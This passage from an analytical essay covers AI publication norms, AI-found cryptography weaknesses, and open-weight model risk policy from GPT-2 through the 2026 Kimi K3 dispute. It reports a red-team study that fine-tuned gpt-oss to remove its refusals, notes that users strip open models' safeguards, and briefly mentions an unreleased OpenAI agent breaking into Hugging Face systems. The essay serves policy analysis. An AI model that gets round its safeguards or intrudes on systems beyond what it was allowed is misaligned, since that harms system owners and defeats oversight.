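| Could they use it? | Often with little skill, once someone has written the code | Only with laboratory skill and equipment | Easily with the weights, less easily with a paper alone |
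| Does a defence exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Sometimes not: HIV still has no vaccine | Only in part, through detection and public wariness |
| Can it spread cheaply? | Yes, through automatic updates | No, people must make and deliver medicines | No, people and institutions must change their habits |

The software column shows why computer security researchers usually disclose what they find. They tell the software's maker first, then wait to publish so that it can issue a patch. Gokaslan pointed out that this delay is often only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for taking much longer. But nobody could issue a patch for GPT-2, so the usual delay for software does not show how long OpenAI should have waited.

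Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that computer security's practice of publishing vulnerabilities suits AI, because AI misuse often exploits how people interact rather than flaws in software. They cite a case in which criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Detecting fake voices might mean monitoring ordinary calls, and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. The defender is often a large company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and might have made the same discovery without the published research.

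They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases", but they did not try to measure that fraction. They also left out every benefit of openness unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper that does more to help misuse than to prevent it may still be worth publishing.

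### Proposed norms for publication

Other proposals were more practical. In 2019 Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, with AI-generated media in mind, reviewed how fields such as biology and computer security handle risky work. They took no position on what researchers should withhold, but suggested that AI researchers consult experts on the likely harms, discuss those harms regularly at conferences and build institutions to handle restricted releases, which individual teams find burdensome.

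The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, started work on publication norms with OpenAI's help in 2019. Salesforce tried out an early version of the Partnership's review process before publishing its own language model. In 2021 the Partnership issued voluntary recommendations. It asked laboratories to consider a project's possible consequences early on, as the Fink committee had wanted biologists to do, and asked conferences and journals to include those consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

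### AI discoveries about encryption

In late 2026 the question of what to publish arose in a new form, because AI models had begun to make sensitive discoveries. On 16 November the AI company Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers results on lattice cryptography that an internal version of its model Claude had found. Lattice cryptography is a leading type of "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The company also shared the results with the US government before publishing four papers on 30 November.

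A panel that included some of these cryptographers published its own view the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel judged that the one attack in the papers fell far short of breaking current US standards, since it would need vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. It expected improvements, and advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum systems and to choose the highest security level they can. It also asked AI laboratories to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the laboratories had tried to break them. The request is sensible because users cannot tell a strong system from an untested one if laboratories report only their successes.

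Publication was fairly easy to justify here, since attackers gained nothing they could use soon and defenders learned where to be careful. It also ended some confusion. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that false rumours had circulated beforehand that someone had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method.

Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, told operators of the most sensitive US networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Ollie Whitehouse, a senior official at Britain's cybersecurity agency, confirmed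 that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work, but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

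Shevlane and Dafoe's questions have mixed answers in this case. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so another laboratory with a strong enough model probably could too. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which leaves governments as the main concern. The companies say their findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, so moving systems to those standards is a defence, but it takes far longer than distributing a software patch. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

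So there is a good case for announcing a problem while withholding the details, but only until adversaries find it themselves. Secrecy also makes the defence harder to organise. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), told organisations to start with high-risk and critical systems. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that NIST did not say which algorithms are affected. He fears a rushed and expensive upgrade in which important systems fail. The NSA did list several encryption methods for operators of its most sensitive networks to remove, but it did not say whether anyone had weakened them.

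The US government may soon make more of these decisions itself. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request (republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Its anonymous sources said the agency was considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

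OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Shevlane and Dafoe exclude a similar argument, that another researcher will publish the result, but Soghoian's worry includes the possibility that an adversary will find it and keep quiet. Shevlane and Dafoe do count that possibility in their framework, and it weakens the case for a long pause, because American defenders would stop looking for weaknesses while others continued.

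Withholding a paper may also achieve little if customers can use a similar model to find the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are therefore strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models as well, so that these models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

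## Open-weight models and releases that cannot be withdrawn (2023–2026)

OpenAI could have stopped its staged release of GPT-2 at any point before November 2019, when it published the full model. After that, it could not get the weights back. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the best of these models can now carry out parts of a cyberattack on their own.

A journal cannot make people forget a paper either, but a reader who wants to misuse one usually has to repeat the work. Someone who downloads weights has the working system. A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can look for misuse, ban customers, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. It gives up all of this when it publishes the weights. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and they can run the model on private machines where the developer cannot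 see what they do. Taking the files off a website does little once people have copies. The French company Mistral released one model through a file-sharing network designed so that no single party controls it, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). (NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is part of the US Commerce Department.)

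Users sometimes write prompts that get around a closed model's safeguards, but the company can respond when it notices. Much of the usefulness of open models comes from the developer's loss of control. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to anyone, and researchers can study a model that its developer cannot alter or retire.

### The "dual-use foundation model"

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that created a category for the models the government was most worried about. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that:

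- learns from broad data, generally without people labelling it;
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights);
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety, or would do so after easy modification.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if it had safeguards against these uses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

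The government could have dropped "dual-use" from the name without changing which models this definition covers. A general-purpose model can write a job application or a fraudulent email, so a definition based only on having good and bad uses would cover nearly all such models. The fourth condition, which concerns only harm, is mainly what narrows the definition. At most, the label reminds readers that banning these models would mean losing their benefits.

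NTIA took the size condition to mean at least 10 billion parameters, but acknowledged that many capable models are smaller and that developers keep getting more capability from fewer parameters. The phrase about easy modification was the most useful part for open models, because it made assessors consider what a model could be modified to do after release.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, proposed borrowing a narrower category from biology, dual use research of concern (DURC). They wanted "dual use" to apply only where there is a potential for large-scale harm. They took the seven categories of experiment that the US biosecurity board had listed in 2007 and rewrote each for language models. For example, disrupting immunity became outpacing the tools that detect fake content. Changing the range of hosts became widening the range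 of people who can misuse a model as costs fall. Making a population more susceptible became society's growing reliance on AI-generated text.

These analogies are too loose to help a reviewer tell a worrying project from a harmless one, as the originals did. A biologist can usually say whether a planned experiment might change which species a virus infects, but falling costs and growing reliance are trends across the whole industry. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on powerful generative AI in general should count as DURC. That category would cover most of a field, whereas journals had flagged very few biology papers.

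They acknowledge other weaknesses. DURC rules work mainly through government funding, which the big AI developers do not need, and one country's rules cannot stop misuse in another. The benefits of a model with no particular purpose are hard to weigh. They also worry that the rules could stop people from publishing models online. They still think the category would have symbolic and political value, and they pair it with practical recommendations, including standard tests for abuse, attempts by independent testers to make models misbehave, and publication of the results with the model. The testing proposals are good, but a government could adopt them without applying the DURC label.

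### The marginal-risk argument

Biden's order also asked for advice on models with published weights. NTIA collected 332 public comments and answered in July 2024. It based its advice on marginal risk, meaning the extra risk a release creates, given what people could already do without it. If people can find the same dangerous information with a search engine, restricting the model achieves little.

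NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from smaller models and other technology, such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from open models already available, because no rule can recall those. NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits.

By this standard, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, possibly by restricting access to models. It wanted officials to measure, among other things, the time between a capability's appearance in the leading closed models and its appearance in open ones.

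Monitoring usually suits risks that build up slowly and can be reversed, but the release of open weights cannot be reversed. NTIA recognized that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence for a restriction might arrive only after the release it should have prevented. Its best answer was for officials to test today's closed models as a warning of what open models might be able to do months later. This works only if the delay is long enough for officials to act.

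Marginal risk can also mislead when developers assess it one release at a time. If ten successive releases are each 5 per cent more capable than the best open model before them, the tenth is 63 per cent more capable than the original model, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little. NTIA itself warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

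### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one, whereas developers had generally tested such models as released, by checking how often they refused dangerous requests. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Playing that role, they produced versions that almost never refused and were as capable at biology or hacking as they could make them.

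OpenAI compared modified versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

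The hacking version hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level security puzzles was within the margin of error, and every model, including o3, scored zero in simulated computer networks unless the researchers gave it hints. The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked security knowledge.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that on most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore had an argument about absolute danger as well as one about marginal risk. The first is much stronger, for the reason given in the ten-release example. Wallace and colleagues likewise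 tell developers to consider both absolute and marginal risk.

OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release, but its design is a clear improvement on counting refusals. The results probably err in both directions. OpenAI did not give the rival models the same treatment, which makes gpt-oss look more advanced by comparison than it was. OpenAI also used small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get further.

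### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove safeguards, a developer might try to build a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts about risky biology. The stricter filter discarded about 8 to 9 per cent of documents. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training, even when a second program rechecked the flagged texts.

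The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered ones on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within several hundred steps.

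The filtered models could still use an answer when someone gave them a passage containing it, and none of the defences the team tried withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can look up the passage may not need the model. This is reasonable for simple facts, but less so for a model that can explain and apply what it reads. A 6.9-billion-parameter model can barely do that.

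OpenAI had less encouraging results when it roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, as the model still did as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn a subject from half the usual texts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of the relevant ones. A developer who wants this protection probably has to filter thoroughly and accept losing some harmless biology too.

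### How long the delay is

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the measurement NTIA had wanted. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the delay as the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the open model that matches it. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 security tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. It also ran them ten times through a simulated attack on a corporate network, a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

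The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper to run. One long run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, so an attacker could afford many more attempts.

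AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Four months is enough to fix urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer to replace old systems. The estimate covers only cyber abilities, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. It also does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

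### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights by 27 July. The model scored close to the best American models on general benchmarks and cost much less. American companies were already using Moonshot's earlier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor had used one to help build its product.

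AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published test results four days before the weights were due. According to their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test built on 41 real flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models averaged 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

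K3 was a clear advance on earlier open models but well behind the closed ones. The two governments knew this beforehand but had no power over the release. TechInformed reported that Moonshot published the weights under a licence that requires some businesses selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Such terms restrain companies that obey contracts but would not deter a criminal.

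On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several indirect measures the year before, such as putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist or making American companies that host their models liable for security breaches, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked them all. Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an outright ban would be very hard to enforce because people can download the weights.

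The administration defended open-weight models in general but publicly accused Moonshot of theft, saying the company had copied Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

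Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, appeared on 24 July with the signatures of 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on Anthropic's website on 27 July.

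Despite their quarrel, both sides oppose a ban on open-weight models and want narrow measures against illicit distillation. They also agree that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, and that a developer cannot take them back. Amodei adds that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

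The signatories and Amodei disagree about whether broad access makes people safer. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also say that more flaws will be found and fixed if many teams are looking for them, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

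Amodei somewhat overstates the signatories' position. He says they believe broad access "necessarily" favours defenders, but they wrote only that defenders need comparable models and that openness "may be" an important path to safety. The two sides also argue from different fields. The signatories' argument is mostly about computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can often patch it, while Amodei's strongest case is one where no patch exists. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about offence and defence would probably have different answers in the two fields, so both sides could be right about their own example.

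Even in computer security, the signatories still have to show that defenders need *open* models, since defenders can pay for closed ones that are months ahead. One incident that July supports them. After an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company said it had used GLM-5.2 in its response. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary that opposes a ban, cites the case to question whether open systems are riskier. But one case is weak evidence about which side gains more overall, particularly as attackers seldom announce which model they used.

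In practice, the two sides differ over testing. Amodei wants governments to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The signatories also favour testing, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and no "premature restrictions". Waiting for demonstrated harm is often sensible for a product that a company can recall, but it is a poor rule for weights, because nobody can recall the copies that would cause the harm. One weakness of Amodei's proposal, which he admits, is that it would need China's cooperation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market depend on passing such tests. That would give Moonshot a reason to take part, but if Moonshot published the weights anyway, anyone could still get them.

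Each side would profit from its own position. Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to run open models, and Amodei wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China. Other signatories host open models, build products on them or invest in companies that do. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and K3 undercut the leading American models on price. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Amodei conceded a ban would protect companies like his but said this had never been his goal. His opposition to a ban weakens the simplest version of Sacks's accusation, though mandatory testing could also burden Anthropic's rivals. Google and OpenAI have interests on both sides because they sell closed models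 and publish open ones.

In August, the White House introduced a voluntary arrangement that lets companies submit closed models for government review before release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The arrangement states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, and it leaves the treatment of Chinese models for later.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) that the company had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot did this by removing hacking material from the training data before it released the weights.

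Moonshot also says that the model rivals the top American ones at coding, which may limit how much the removal can achieve. Hacking skill probably comes largely from general ability at programming and carrying out long tasks, so a model that improves at both could become better at hacking even with little hacking material in its training data. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is consistent with this, since weak general skills limited that model more than a lack of security knowledge did.

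Filtering probably worked in *Deep Ignorance* because O'Brien and colleagues removed facts that a small model cannot easily work out for itself. But finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it, so removing that skill completely would also make the model worse at writing secure code. Filtering may therefore separate harmful from useful capability fairly well when the harm depends on specialised knowledge, but poorly when it depends on general competence.

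Anyone with the weights can also try to train K3.1 Pro on the missing material. Finding out how much hacking ability they could restore would require a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.
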